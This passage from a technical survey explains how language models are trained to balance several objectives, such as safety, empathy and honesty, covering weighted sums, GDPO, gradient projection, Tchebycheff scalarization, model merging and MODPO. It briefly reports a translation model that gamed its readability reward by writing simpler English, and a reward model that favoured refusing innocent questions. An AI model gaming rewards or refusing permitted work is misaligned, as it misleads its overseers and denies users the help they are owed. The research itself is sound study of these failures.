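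A policy that chooses at random between the safe and the warm reply, half the time each, averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both rewards than the balanced reply's (0.4, 0.4). If only averages matter, the policy loses nothing by missing the balanced reply. Qiu and colleagues show that this holds in general. When policies may choose at random, the averages they can achieve form a convex shape, with no dents, and weighted sums with positive weights reach every Pareto-optimal policy. Weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal policies when a policy must always respond in the same way. Language models normally sample their replies, and *Panacea* (2024) proves, under its own assumptions, that weighted sums recover the whole front for RLHF, DPO and supervised fine-tuning.

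A user may be unable to select a trade-off even when a weighted sum can reach it. At equal weights, the safe reply, the warm reply and every mixture of the two have a weighted sum of 0.5, so the weights don't determine whether the model splits its replies 50/50 or 90/10. The best policy always writes the safe reply when safety has 51% of the weight, and never writes it when safety has 49%. Qiu and colleagues consider this poor control the main weakness of weighted sums for policies that choose their replies at random.

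The KL penalty makes the switch gradual. If the starting model writes all three replies equally often, the best policy writes the safe reply exp((2w − 1)/β) times as often as the warm one. At a safety weight of 60%, this ratio is 2.7 when β is 0.2 and 55 when β is 0.05. At equal weights, the policy still writes the balanced reply 23% of the time when β is 0.2 and 6% when β is 0.05.

### Averages and single replies

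The even mixture scores (0.5, 0.5) on average, but no single reply has that score. Half the users get a safe reply with no warmth, and the other half get a warm reply with no regard for safety. A user who wants some of each would prefer the balanced reply, even though the mixture dominates it on average.

Medicine has the same difficulty. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment that trades off a cure against side effects, where each patient cares only about their own outcome. The 2014 survey adds that choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip may be inappropriate, regardless of the effect on average outcomes.

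The disagreement is about whether to apply the user's preferences before or after averaging. Let u be a function that turns a set of scores into the user's satisfaction. A developer can maximize u(E[r]), the satisfaction that the average scores would give, or E[u(r)], the average satisfaction with actual replies. Suppose a user's satisfaction equals the lower of the two scores. The mixture's average scores give a satisfaction of 0.5, against 0.4 for the balanced reply. But each reply in the mixture scores zero on one objective, so this user's average satisfaction with the actual replies is 0.

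Hayes and colleagues recommend E[u(r)] when a single run matters to the user, as for a commuter who must get to work on time every day and can't offset a late arrival with an early one. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) lists risk, fairness and saturation (where more of something stops being useful) as preferences for which it matters whether u is applied before or after averaging. The two formulas always agree for a weighted sum, so no choice of weights can express an objection to extreme replies. A company that runs a chatbot for millions of people may reasonably care about averages, but most of the users whose weights it applies do not.

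### When one reward outweighs the others

Suppose safety scores vary by 5 among a model's replies to a prompt, and empathy scores vary by 0.2. A user asks for 20% safety and 80% empathy. Safety then contributes differences of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 to the weighted sum, and empathy contributes differences of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Safety's share of the total is 1.0/1.16, or about 86%, even though its weight is 20%. To reduce that share to 20%, the user would have to set the safety weight to about 1%.

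*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the training signal equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. In the example, this correlation is 0.99 for safety and 0.16 for empathy, so empathy, the objective the user cares about most, would have almost no effect on training.

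Their translation experiments show how badly this can go. They trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores in their training curves. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In a printed example, it "translates" an English sentence into simpler English and gets a readability score of 0.99 out of 1. Its accuracy score is still 0.57, compared with 0.69 for a real translation, so a reward with such a narrow range does little to discourage this behavior. GPT-4o-mini, as a judge, preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time.

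A developer can correct for scale once, by dividing each reward by how much it varies over a sample of responses. The weights then have a fixed meaning, but the correction goes out of date as training changes the responses. Many recent methods instead correct the scale continuously, within each group of responses to the same prompt.

### Standardizing the sum or each reward

GRPO has the policy write several replies to each prompt and compares them with one another. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them first and standardize the sum:

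$$A_j = \frac{s_j-\mathrm{mean}(s)}{\mathrm{std}(s)},\qquad s_j=\sum_k w_k\,r_{k,j}$$

Here j indexes the replies in the group and k indexes the objectives. Dividing by the standard deviation of the sum changes the size of the advantages but not the balance between objectives, so a reward with a wide range still dominates the sum.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, standardize each reward separately and apply the weights afterwards:

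$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) then standardizes these advantages again over the whole training batch, so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. A few months earlier, Ichihara and colleagues had proposed standardizing each reward separately, without the batch step.

The table shows an example with a group of three replies, with the rewards weighted 20% safety and 80% empathy. As in the previous example, the scores have standard deviations of 5 and 0.2. The GDPO column leaves out the batch step.

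| Reply | Safety | Empathy | Weighted sum | Advantage, sum standardized (GRPO) | Advantage, each reward standardized (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | 0.3 | 1.24 | **0.90** | −0.60 |
| E | 0 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.17 | **0.80** |
| F | −5 | 0.5 | −0.60 | −1.07 | −0.20 |

For reply D, the standardized scores are (5 − 0)/5 = 1 for safety and (0.3 − 0.5)/0.2 = −1 for empathy. Their weighted sum is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. GRPO pushes hardest toward D, the safest and least empathetic reply. GDPO pushes toward E, the most empathetic reply, which matches the user's 80% weight on empathy.

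GDPO also preserves information that summing the rewards discards. Liu and colleagues give an example with two replies and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one reply earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves more generally that standardizing the sum discards information about which rewards a reply earned.

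The drawback of GDPO is that the weights no longer set a fixed trade-off between rewards. In the raw weighted sum at 20% and 80%, losing 1 point of safety and gaining 0.25 of empathy cancel out on every prompt. Under GDPO, at the spreads in the table, the same swap raises the advantage by 0.96. On a prompt where all the replies are about equally safe, a safety difference of 0.1 can count as much as a difference of 5 on another prompt. Karouzos and Aletras (2026) acknowledge in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* that such training need not optimize any fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards.

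Rare failures gain influence in the same way. If 15 of 16 replies pass a safety test, the failing one has a standardized score of −3.75, which contributes −0.75 at a 20% weight. An 80% weight on empathy contributes about as much when half the replies pass an empathy test. A developer might welcome this for safety, though it is more influence than one would expect from a 20% weight.

Standardizing rewards doesn't correct for overlap between them. Suppose a user gives equal weights to empathy, sensitivity and honesty, and empathy and sensitivity scores have a correlation of 0.9, while honesty is uncorrelated with both. The weighted sum then in effect counts warmth twice. By Ichihara and colleagues' formula for standardized rewards, empathy and sensitivity each have a correlation of 0.87 with the training signal, compared with 0.46 for honesty. *CorrGRPO* (2026) takes correlations between rewards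 into account, but when combined with GDPO it multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor, which leaves the imbalance unchanged.

### Does standardizing each reward help?

In Liu and colleagues' tests, GDPO mostly did better than GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools correctly and in a set format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and 80.7% of outputs were correctly formatted with GDPO, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. When they instead removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the model never learned the format and scored 0% on it. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation task, standardizing each reward raised the Llama model's win rate against its untrained version from 35.6% to 68.8%.

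Karouzos and Aletras ran a cleaner test in a steerable model. Their method, LambdaMix, mixes one adapter per objective according to the weights. They trained it with and without per-reward standardization, keeping the batch step both times. For Qwen3.5-9B, trained to be helpful and harmless on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, hypervolume was 0.8735 with standardization and 0.8481 without. The table also includes their results on two other tasks: solving maths problems while following instructions about the answer's form, and rewriting comments to hide clues about the writer while keeping the wording.

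| Task | Model | Hypervolume with | Hypervolume without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | Qwen3.5-9B | **0.8735** | 0.8481 |
| Maths with instructions | Olmo 3 7B | **0.5291** | 0.5136 |
| Maths with instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | **0.8099** | 0.7587 |
| Maths with instructions | Qwen3-4B | 0.6558 | **0.7372** |
| Maths with instructions | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8895 | **0.8978** |
| Rewriting | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3858 | **0.4378** |
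| Rewriting | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.4464 | **0.4552** |

Standardizing the rewards helped all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, where the scores come from two learned reward models with arbitrary scales. It helped only two of four models on maths and neither of two on rewriting. The maths rewards already run from 0 to 1, so their scales needed less correction, and Karouzos and Aletras suggest that standardizing them shifts a balance that was already reasonable. Safety, empathy and honesty scores from separately trained reward models seem more like the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, where standardizing helped.

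A practitioner's log, *What Broke & Why* (2026), reports four attempts at GDPO-style training, one with five rewards, none of which beat the existing baseline. One run ran out of memory at about step 213, so not every failure is evidence against the method. The log mainly attributes the failures to standardizing all the rewards, which it says diluted the most important one, correctness.

Even when rewards have equal scales, weights may have little effect if one objective is much easier than the other. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the length weight from 50% to 43% or 33% changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a maths competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was 20%. Keeping answers short is so much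 easier than getting them right that the model does it at almost any weight. The same may be true of empathy and honesty, since adding a kind sentence is easier than getting a difficult fact right.

### Conflicting gradients

Rewards can also conflict inside the model's parameters. The gradient of an objective is the direction of parameter change that raises its score fastest. A training step raises an objective's score if the step and the objective's gradient point in broadly the same direction, which means that their dot product is positive. (To get the dot product, multiply matching entries and add the results.)

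In a model with two parameters, the safety gradient might be g₁ = (1, 0) and the empathy gradient g₂ = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so a step that follows either gradient alone lowers the other score. At equal weights, the combined step is (0, 0.5). Its dot product with g₁ is 0 and with g₂ is 0.5, so empathy improves and safety doesn't, even though the user weighted them equally. With 40% of the weight on safety and 60% on empathy, the step is (−0.2, 0.6), and safety gets worse.

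Gradient projection removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. The projected empathy gradient is

$$g_2' = g_2-\frac{g_2\cdot g_1}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\,g_1 = (-1,1)+(1,0) = (0,1)$$

and the same calculation turns g₁ into (0.5, 0.5). At equal weights, the combined step is now (0.25, 0.75). Its dot products are 0.25 with g₁ and 0.5 with g₂, so both scores rise. With two objectives, a small enough projected step never lowers either score, whatever the weights.

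This helps early in training, when a model can still improve on everything, but it becomes a problem for steering later. At the Pareto front the two gradients point in opposite directions, the projection reduces both to zero, and training stops. With a weighted sum, training would continue along the front, giving up safety for empathy until the trade matched the weights. A user who sets 90% empathy has agreed to that trade, but strict projection prevents it. The weights can still affect which point on the front training reaches first, but only indirectly.

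Recent methods adjust gradients less rigidly. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), known as GAPO, keeps separate losses for helpfulness and harmlessness and solves a small constrained optimization problem at each step to find a single update direction. It starts from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and uses scores from the PKU team's reward and cost models. Karouzos and Aletras describe GAPO as rescaling the objectives' gradients, which addresses the problem that a large gradient can dominate a small one, just as a reward with a wide range can dominate one with a narrow range. They describe RACO (reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives) as correcting conflicting gradients while learning directly from preference pairs, so it needs no reward models. A third method, MMPO, combines projection with constraints and reward preprocessing.

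All such methods need a separate gradient for each objective, which takes more computation and memory than the single gradient of a weighted sum. They also treat conflicts caused by a flawed reward model the same way as real ones. If a harmlessness model rewards refusals of innocent questions, its gradient will conflict with the helpfulness gradient, and projection will remove the part of the helpfulness gradient that opposes those refusals.

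### Tchebycheff scalarization

Non-linear formulas can select the balanced replies that a weighted sum misses. The best known is Tchebycheff scalarization, which looks at how far each objective falls short of its best attainable value z and minimizes the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{k}\; w_k\,\big(z_k-V_k(\pi)\big)$$

V_k is the policy's average score on objective k. Among the safe, warm and balanced replies, the best values on the two objectives are (1, 1). At equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for both the safe and the warm reply and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the balanced reply, so the balanced reply is preferred.

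The same thing happens to a lesser degree in the job-loss example. At 50% safety, 30% empathy and 20% honesty, the weighted sums for C and A were nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.70. The largest weighted shortfalls are 0.075 for C, 0.15 for B and 0.18 for A, so C now wins clearly, and small errors in a reward model would be less likely to change the result.

The result still depends on whether the developer applies the formula before or after averaging. If the developer applies it to average scores, the random mixture of safe and warm replies comes out best, with a shortfall of 0.25. If they apply it to each reply, the mixture's average shortfall rises to 0.5 and the balanced reply comes out best. The per-reply version suits individual users better and is easier to train with, since it is just another score for each response.

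However, the formula gives users much finer control when it is applied to averages. The best policy under a weighted sum jumps from always warm to always safe as the safety weight passes 50%. If a user sets 70% safety with Tchebycheff scalarization, the policy writes the safe reply 70% of the time, because 0.7 × (1 − 0.7) equals 0.3 × 0.7. Qiu and colleagues favour the method for this reason, and because it can reach every Pareto-optimal policy even when policies can't choose at random.

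Minimizing the largest weighted shortfall has several drawbacks. The developer needs to know the best attainable value of each objective, which might take a separate training run per objective. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for resource-allocation problems, uses a running estimate during training instead. The maximum also depends only on the worst objective, so training optimizes that one until another becomes the worst, and these abrupt switches make optimization harder. The formula can also score two results equally when one is better. For example, with best values of (1, 1) and equal weights, (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) have the same largest shortfall.

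The 2014 survey gives a version that adds a small multiple of the weighted sum of the shortfalls, which breaks such ties. Another remedy replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation that gives every objective some influence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the smooth version is better at separating Pareto-optimal policies from those that merely tie with them. In *GraphAllocBench*, the smooth version achieved the most robust hypervolume on fronts with deep dents, though those experiments didn't involve language models.

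A developer can also choose a method between the weighted sum and Tchebycheff scalarization. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) treats these two as the ends of one family, the p-norms, which raise each weighted shortfall to the power p, add them up and take the p-th root. At p = 1 the result is equivalent to the weighted sum, and as p grows the largest shortfall increasingly determines the result. The balanced reply already has the lowest p-norm at p = 2, with 0.42 against 0.5 for the extremes. Scale remains a problem throughout the family, because a reward with a wide range will usually have the largest shortfall.

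### Rewards that count only under a condition

Another non-linear option is to count one reward only when another is high enough. Liu and colleagues tried this after finding that the length weight had little effect. They rewarded a short answer only if it was also correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Each cut in the length weight also now produced more long answers, as intended. Based on its failed runs, *What Broke & Why* similarly recommends counting secondary rewards only once the answer is correct.

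For a user who cares about both empathy and honesty, the developer could count empathy only in replies with an honesty score of at least 0.6. In the job-loss example, with weights of 10% safety, 80% empathy and 10% honesty, the warm but misleading reply B then drops from 0.82 to 0.10, and C wins with 0.665. B could still win if the other replies scored worse, whereas a hard constraint would rule it out.

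The threshold makes the result sensitive to small scoring errors. A reply with an honesty score of 0.61 keeps all its credit for empathy, while one with 0.59 loses all of it, and the reward model may not be accurate to 0.02. Making empathy depend on honesty also puts honesty first whatever weights the user sets, so the developer has already made part of the user's choice.

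## Training one model per objective and mixing the results

Each fixed-weight model needs its own training run, so covering three objectives with weights in steps of 10% takes 66 runs. Training one specialist model per objective takes three runs, and the developer then combines the specialists to produce every other trade-off. This saves computation, but it works only if a mixture of a safety specialist and an empathy specialist behaves like a model trained to balance the two.

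### Averaging parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed the simplest combination. They train copies of one starting model, each on a different reward, and average the copies' parameters in proportion to the user's weights:

$$\theta(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\theta_k$$

Here θ_k contains all the parameters of the specialist for objective k. With weights of 50% safety, 30% empathy and 20% honesty, each parameter in the merged model is 50% of the safety specialist's value plus 30% of the empathy specialist's and 20% of the honesty specialist's. If the specialists are adapters on one frozen model, only the adapters' corrections need averaging. The merged model is no larger or slower than a single specialist.

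Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that works poorly. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by u and then by v returns the input unchanged when u = v = 1 and also when u = v = −1. Averaging these two versions gives u = v = 0, so the resulting network always returns zero. Large networks trained from different random starting points have a similar problem, because they can store the same ability in different places.

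Starting from the same model keeps the specialists' parameters close together. Suppose both start at u = v = 1, and training moves one to (1.2, 1) and the other to (1, 1.2). Each now multiplies its input by 1.2, and their average, (1.1, 1.1), multiplies it by 1.21. For small changes like these, the output depends almost linearly on the parameters, so averaging parameters has about the same effect as averaging predictions.

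Specialists have been found empirically to stay close enough, and Rame and colleagues state what they need from this finding as two working hypotheses. The first is that the merged model's score on each objective is at least the weighted average of the specialists' scores. If the specialists score (0.90, 0.30) and (0.60, 0.90) on safety and empathy, an even merge should score at least (0.75, 0.60). This is a weak requirement, since a company could get the same averages by sending half its users to each specialist. The second, much stronger hypothesis is that the merged models make up the Pareto front.

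The 2023 experiments supported both. With LLaMA-7B, the merged models scored above the straight line between the specialists' scores, and on summarization they came close to models trained separately for each weight vector. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. Merging scored 0.367 on news articles, against 0.340 for the separately trained models, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 1.186. But these rewards were probably easier to combine than safety and empathy. In the question-answering, review-writing and assistant tasks, all the reward models scored replies on adequacy and differed mainly in how they were built.

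Joel Jang and colleagues proposed Personalized Soups later in 2023. According to *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it also trains each specialist on one reward and uses the user's weights as the merging coefficients. It therefore relies on the same assumption, and the problems below apply to it too.

### Where the average misses

Xie and colleagues give an example in which averaging goes wrong. A model has two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

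$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

The first specialist ends up at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). The second reward falls four times as fast as the first when y moves away from its best value, so the best model at equal weights is at (2, −0.6), closer to the second specialist on y. Averaging the two specialists gives (2, 0), where the weighted sum is 0.9 lower than at the best model.

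Giving the second specialist 71% instead of 50% cuts the shortfall to 0.26, but changing the coefficients can't eliminate it because the best model doesn't lie on the line between the specialists. Plain averaging would be exact if both rewards fell equally fast in every direction. There is no reason to expect this of safety and empathy, since a small change to the model might ruin one score and barely affect the other. The original Rewarded Soups recipe includes a search over coefficients on held-out prompts, which fixes the error from poorly chosen coefficients but not the error from staying on the line.

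In 2026, Karouzos and Aletras tested averaging on newer models. They trained one adapter for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, merged them at eleven weight settings, and compared the merged models with five fixed-weight models. The last column shows how often an objective's score fell when its weight rose by 10 percentage points.

| Model | Hypervolume, merged | Hypervolume, five fixed-weight models | Merged settings not dominated by another | Steps in the wrong direction |
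|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7373 | 0.7385 | 4 of 11 | 8 of 20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7426 | 0.7409 | 6 of 11 | 4 of 20 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.7479 | 0.7518 | 4 of 11 | 6 of 20 |

Two training runs did as well as five by hypervolume, but the merged models did much less well at giving users control. With the 4-billion-parameter model, users who asked for slightly more of one quality got less of it 40% of the time. Some of these reversals may be noise, since that model's harmlessness score varied by only 0.16 across all eleven settings.

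More elaborate merging rules hardly helped. TIES resolves cases where the specialists' changes have opposite signs, and DARE discards most of the changes and scales up the rest. On the 9-billion-parameter model, TIES scored 0.738 and DARE scored 0.745, about the same as plain averaging.

Letting the coefficients add up to something other than 1 made more difference. Karouzos and Aletras tried 25 pairs of coefficients, each between 0 and 1. For each of the two smaller Qwen models, one pair did at least as well as all the others on both scores. The single model merged with that pair had a higher hypervolume (0.7645 and 0.7598) than eleven averaged ones. An even average halves the changes each specialist learned, which is unnecessary if the two sets of changes are compatible. Much of the apparent trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore came from the merging rule.

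### Bone Soups

Xie and colleagues train each specialist on a mixture of rewards that favours one objective. In their two-parameter example, specialists trained at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) end up much closer to the best compromise, and their even average falls short of it by only 0.0006. The method assumes that the best parameters change roughly in proportion to the weights between the specialists, which is more likely to hold when the specialists are close together.

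The user's weights no longer work as merging coefficients, because each specialist already contains some of both objectives. Suppose the specialists were trained at (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), and the user asks for (0.6, 0.4). The coefficients a and b have to satisfy

$$0.7a+0.3b=0.6,\qquad 0.3a+0.7b=0.4$$

Adding the equations gives a + b = 1. Substituting b = 1 − a into the first gives 0.3 + 0.4a = 0.6, so a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. Using the user's weights directly as a and b would have produced a mixture of 54% and 46%. In Xie and colleagues' tests, using the weights directly lost most of the benefit. It did worse than Rewarded Soups on one of three objective pairs and only slightly better on the other two.

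In general, the mixing coefficients are B⁻¹w, where w holds the user's weights and each column of the matrix B holds the reward weights used to train one specialist. If three specialists are each trained with 70% of the weight on their main objective and 15% on each of the others, the coefficient for specialist k is (w_k − 0.15)/0.55. A user who asks for 50% safety, 30% empathy and 20% honesty then gets coefficients of about 0.64, 0.27 and 0.09.

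If a user gives an objective less than 15% of the weight, its coefficient becomes negative, and the merge extrapolates beyond the specialists. The table shows how quickly this extrapolation grows for two objectives as the specialists become more alike.

| Requested weights | Specialists at 80/20 | Specialists at 70/30 | Specialists at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
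| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.17, −0.17 | 1.50, −0.50 | 2.50, −1.50 |
| (1, 0) | 1.33, −0.33 | 1.75, −0.75 | 3.00, −2.00 |

When the specialists are trained at 60/40, the method builds a model for the first objective alone by starting at the first specialist and moving away from the second by twice the distance between them. Training doesn't check whether models that far from the specialists still work. Xie and colleagues choose the split by training briefly at 80/20, 70/30 and 60/40 and keeping the split with the highest hypervolume.

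In 2025 tests, Bone Soups had a higher hypervolume than Rewarded Soups on all six objective pairs. For helpfulness and harmlessness with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, its hypervolume was 1.24, compared with 1.06 for Rewarded Soups. Eight other sets of reward mixtures, chosen at random, also ranked above Rewarded Soups on three question-answering pairs, so the exact proportions seem to matter less than whether the models are trained on mixtures.

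One reason may be that nothing corrects a single reward model's mistakes. When Xie and colleagues trained a model only for factuality, it drifted from its starting model faster and reached the drift limit that ends training early. A model trained on a mixture of rewards scored higher on factuality, even though factuality had less weight. Similarly, a model trained for empathy with no weight on honesty may develop the factual errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found in warm models, and merging would pass some of them on.

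Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026, with five runs per method. Bone Soups again beat Rewarded Soups on all three objective pairs. On harmlessness and helpfulness, for example, Bone Soups had a hypervolume of 9.48 and Rewarded Soups had 8.79. Lee and colleagues used the 70/30 split. They left out an optional last step that moves the merged model further from its starting point, because the released code tunes that step on data that overlaps with the training set.

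Lee and colleagues also found that the front collapsed on the assistant task at 60/40, the split Xie and colleagues had selected using short runs for question answering with T5-large, a smaller and older model. The coefficients of 3 and −2 are a plausible cause, though they didn't test this. A developer can't assume that the best split for one task will work on another.

### Mixing predictions

Multi-objective decoding leaves the specialists' parameters alone and combines their predictions for each token, the word or part of a word that a model writes at each step. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive the rule from the best policy under a KL penalty. (They are not the group that studied warmth.) If each specialist is the best policy for its own reward, one can recover that reward from its probabilities, as in DPO:

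$$\frac{r_k(x,y)}{\beta}=\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c_k(x)$$

where c_k depends only on the prompt. Putting these expressions into the formula for the best policy under the weighted sum gives

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{w_k}=\;\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k}$$

The starting model cancels because the weights sum to 1. This result is exact for whole responses. In the job-loss example, the starting model writes replies A, B and C equally often, and β is 0.2. Combining three perfect specialists at 10% safety, 80% empathy and 10% honesty produces the warm reply B 63% of the time, as would a model trained on those weights.

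No one can compute the product for every possible response, so Shi and colleagues apply it one token at a time and pick the token with the highest value. Suppose the reply could begin with one of three words, to which the two specialists give these probabilities:

| Next word | Safety specialist | Empathy specialist | Product at 50/50 | Product at 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.245 | **0.350** |
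| "Things" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.245 | 0.171 |
| "It" | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.300** | 0.300 |

At equal weights, the rule picks "It", which is not the most probable word for either specialist. Averaging the probabilities would give 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, so "It" would come last. The product favours words that both specialists give a reasonable probability.

Choosing token by token makes the method approximate. The product for whole responses also depends on how well the specialists agree about the rest of the reply, which the token rule doesn't account for. It could choose an opening to which both specialists assign high probability but which they would continue in incompatible ways. The method works best when agreement on the next token predicts agreement on the whole reply.

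The derivation also assumes that all specialists start from the same model, use the same β and are trained to their optimum. If the safety specialist used a β of 0.1 and the empathy specialist 0.2, equal weights would have the effect of weighting safety at 67% and empathy at 33%. A specialist whose training stopped early would also have less influence than its weight should give it.

Every specialist has to process every token, so three objectives take about three times the computation of a merged model whenever the system runs. The specialists also have to be in memory together, although using adapters on one shared model reduces the memory needed. But they only need to share a tokenizer, the scheme that divides text into tokens. Shi and colleagues combined models with 13 billion and 7 billion parameters, whereas parameter averaging can't combine models of different sizes.

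In their 2024 results, mixing the predictions of Llama 2 specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour earned 12.8% more total reward than Rewarded Soups at equal weights. When balancing harmlessness against humour, however, it did worse than training a separate model for each weight vector. Their theory also suggested an advantage over averaging parameters, since under a KL penalty the best policy need not be any average of the specialists' parameters. Rame and colleagues had themselves found that averaging predictions beat averaging parameters in image captioning, though it took twice the compute to run.

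Multi-objective decoding's advantage over Rewarded Soups mostly disappeared when Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025. Its hypervolume was 1.08 against 1.06 for Rewarded Soups on helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.09 against 1.12 on helpfulness and humour, and 0.62 against 0.61 on two measures of summary quality. It did respond more reliably to the weights. On helpfulness and harmlessness, both scores moved in the requested direction in every comparison between two weight settings, against 84% of comparisons for Rewarded Soups. That reliability might justify the extra computation for some products, but the evidence comes from Llama 2, and the 2026 comparisons by Lee and colleagues and by Karouzos and Aletras didn't include multi-objective decoding.

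## Training from preference pairs

DPO avoids reinforcement learning, but it requires a single label for each preference pair. With several objectives, the same pair can have conflicting labels. In the job-loss example, reply B is better than reply A on empathy but worse on safety and honesty. A multi-objective version of DPO has to turn these labels into one target for the policy that depends on the weights.

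### Weighting the losses

The simplest approach computes the DPO loss on each objective's pairs, multiplies each loss by that objective's weight and adds the results. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this loss weighting and uses it as a baseline.

Loss weighting is easy to run, but it doesn't maximize the weighted sum of rewards. Suppose one reply is 4 points more empathetic than another and 1 point less safe. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 98% of annotators would prefer it for empathy and 27% for safety. If both datasets contain the pair, loss weighting at equal weights trains the policy toward the average, 63%, which corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.5. The weighted sum of rewards gives an advantage of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Loss weighting undercounts strong preferences because a probability can't exceed 100%, however large the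 reward difference.

### Deriving MODPO

Zhou and colleagues propose multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which optimizes the weighted sum of rewards directly. It trains on preference pairs for one objective, here called the anchor, and uses reward models for the others.

The derivation starts from the best policy under a KL penalty when the reward is a weighted sum:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)\Big)$$

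Take two replies, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt. Write Δr_k for the first reply's reward minus the second's on objective k, and define the log-ratio gap as

$$g=\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

The gap measures how far training has shifted the policy toward the first reply relative to the second. Taking logarithms of the best policy for both replies and subtracting removes Z, as in ordinary DPO, and leaves

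$$\beta g=\sum_k w_k\,\Delta r_k$$

The next step solves this for the anchor objective a:

$$\Delta r_a=\frac{1}{w_a}\Big(\beta g-\sum_{k\ne a}w_k\,\Delta r_k\Big)$$

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that annotators prefer the first reply on the anchor objective as σ(Δr_a). Substituting the right-hand side for Δr_a expresses that probability in terms of the policy and the other rewards. The true values of those rewards are unknown, so MODPO uses reward-model estimates, written r̂. Making the anchor's labels as probable as possible then gives the loss

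$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w_a}\,g-\frac{1}{w_a}\sum_{k\ne a}w_k\,\Delta\hat r_k\right)\right]$$

where y₁ is now the reply that annotators preferred on the anchor objective. The second term inside σ is the margin. If the anchor has all the weight, the margin disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO.

The reward models only score replies already in the dataset, so a developer can compute their scores once and reuse them for every weight vector. Zhou and colleagues' implementation adds two lines of code to DPO. Only one objective needs preference pairs, and the others can use any scorer. If no objective has preference labels, the developer can label pairs of replies at random and move every real objective into the margin, since random labels contain no preference.

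As in any weighted sum, the scorers need compatible scales. Here they have to match the anchor's scale, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model.

### A worked example

Suppose empathy is the anchor, β is 0.1, and the weights are 50% empathy and 50% safety. The first reply's empathy reward is 1 higher than the second's. If its safety reward is 0.4 lower, the weighted reward difference is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, and dividing by β gives a target gap of 3. If its safety reward is 0.4 higher, the difference is 0.7 and the target gap is 7.

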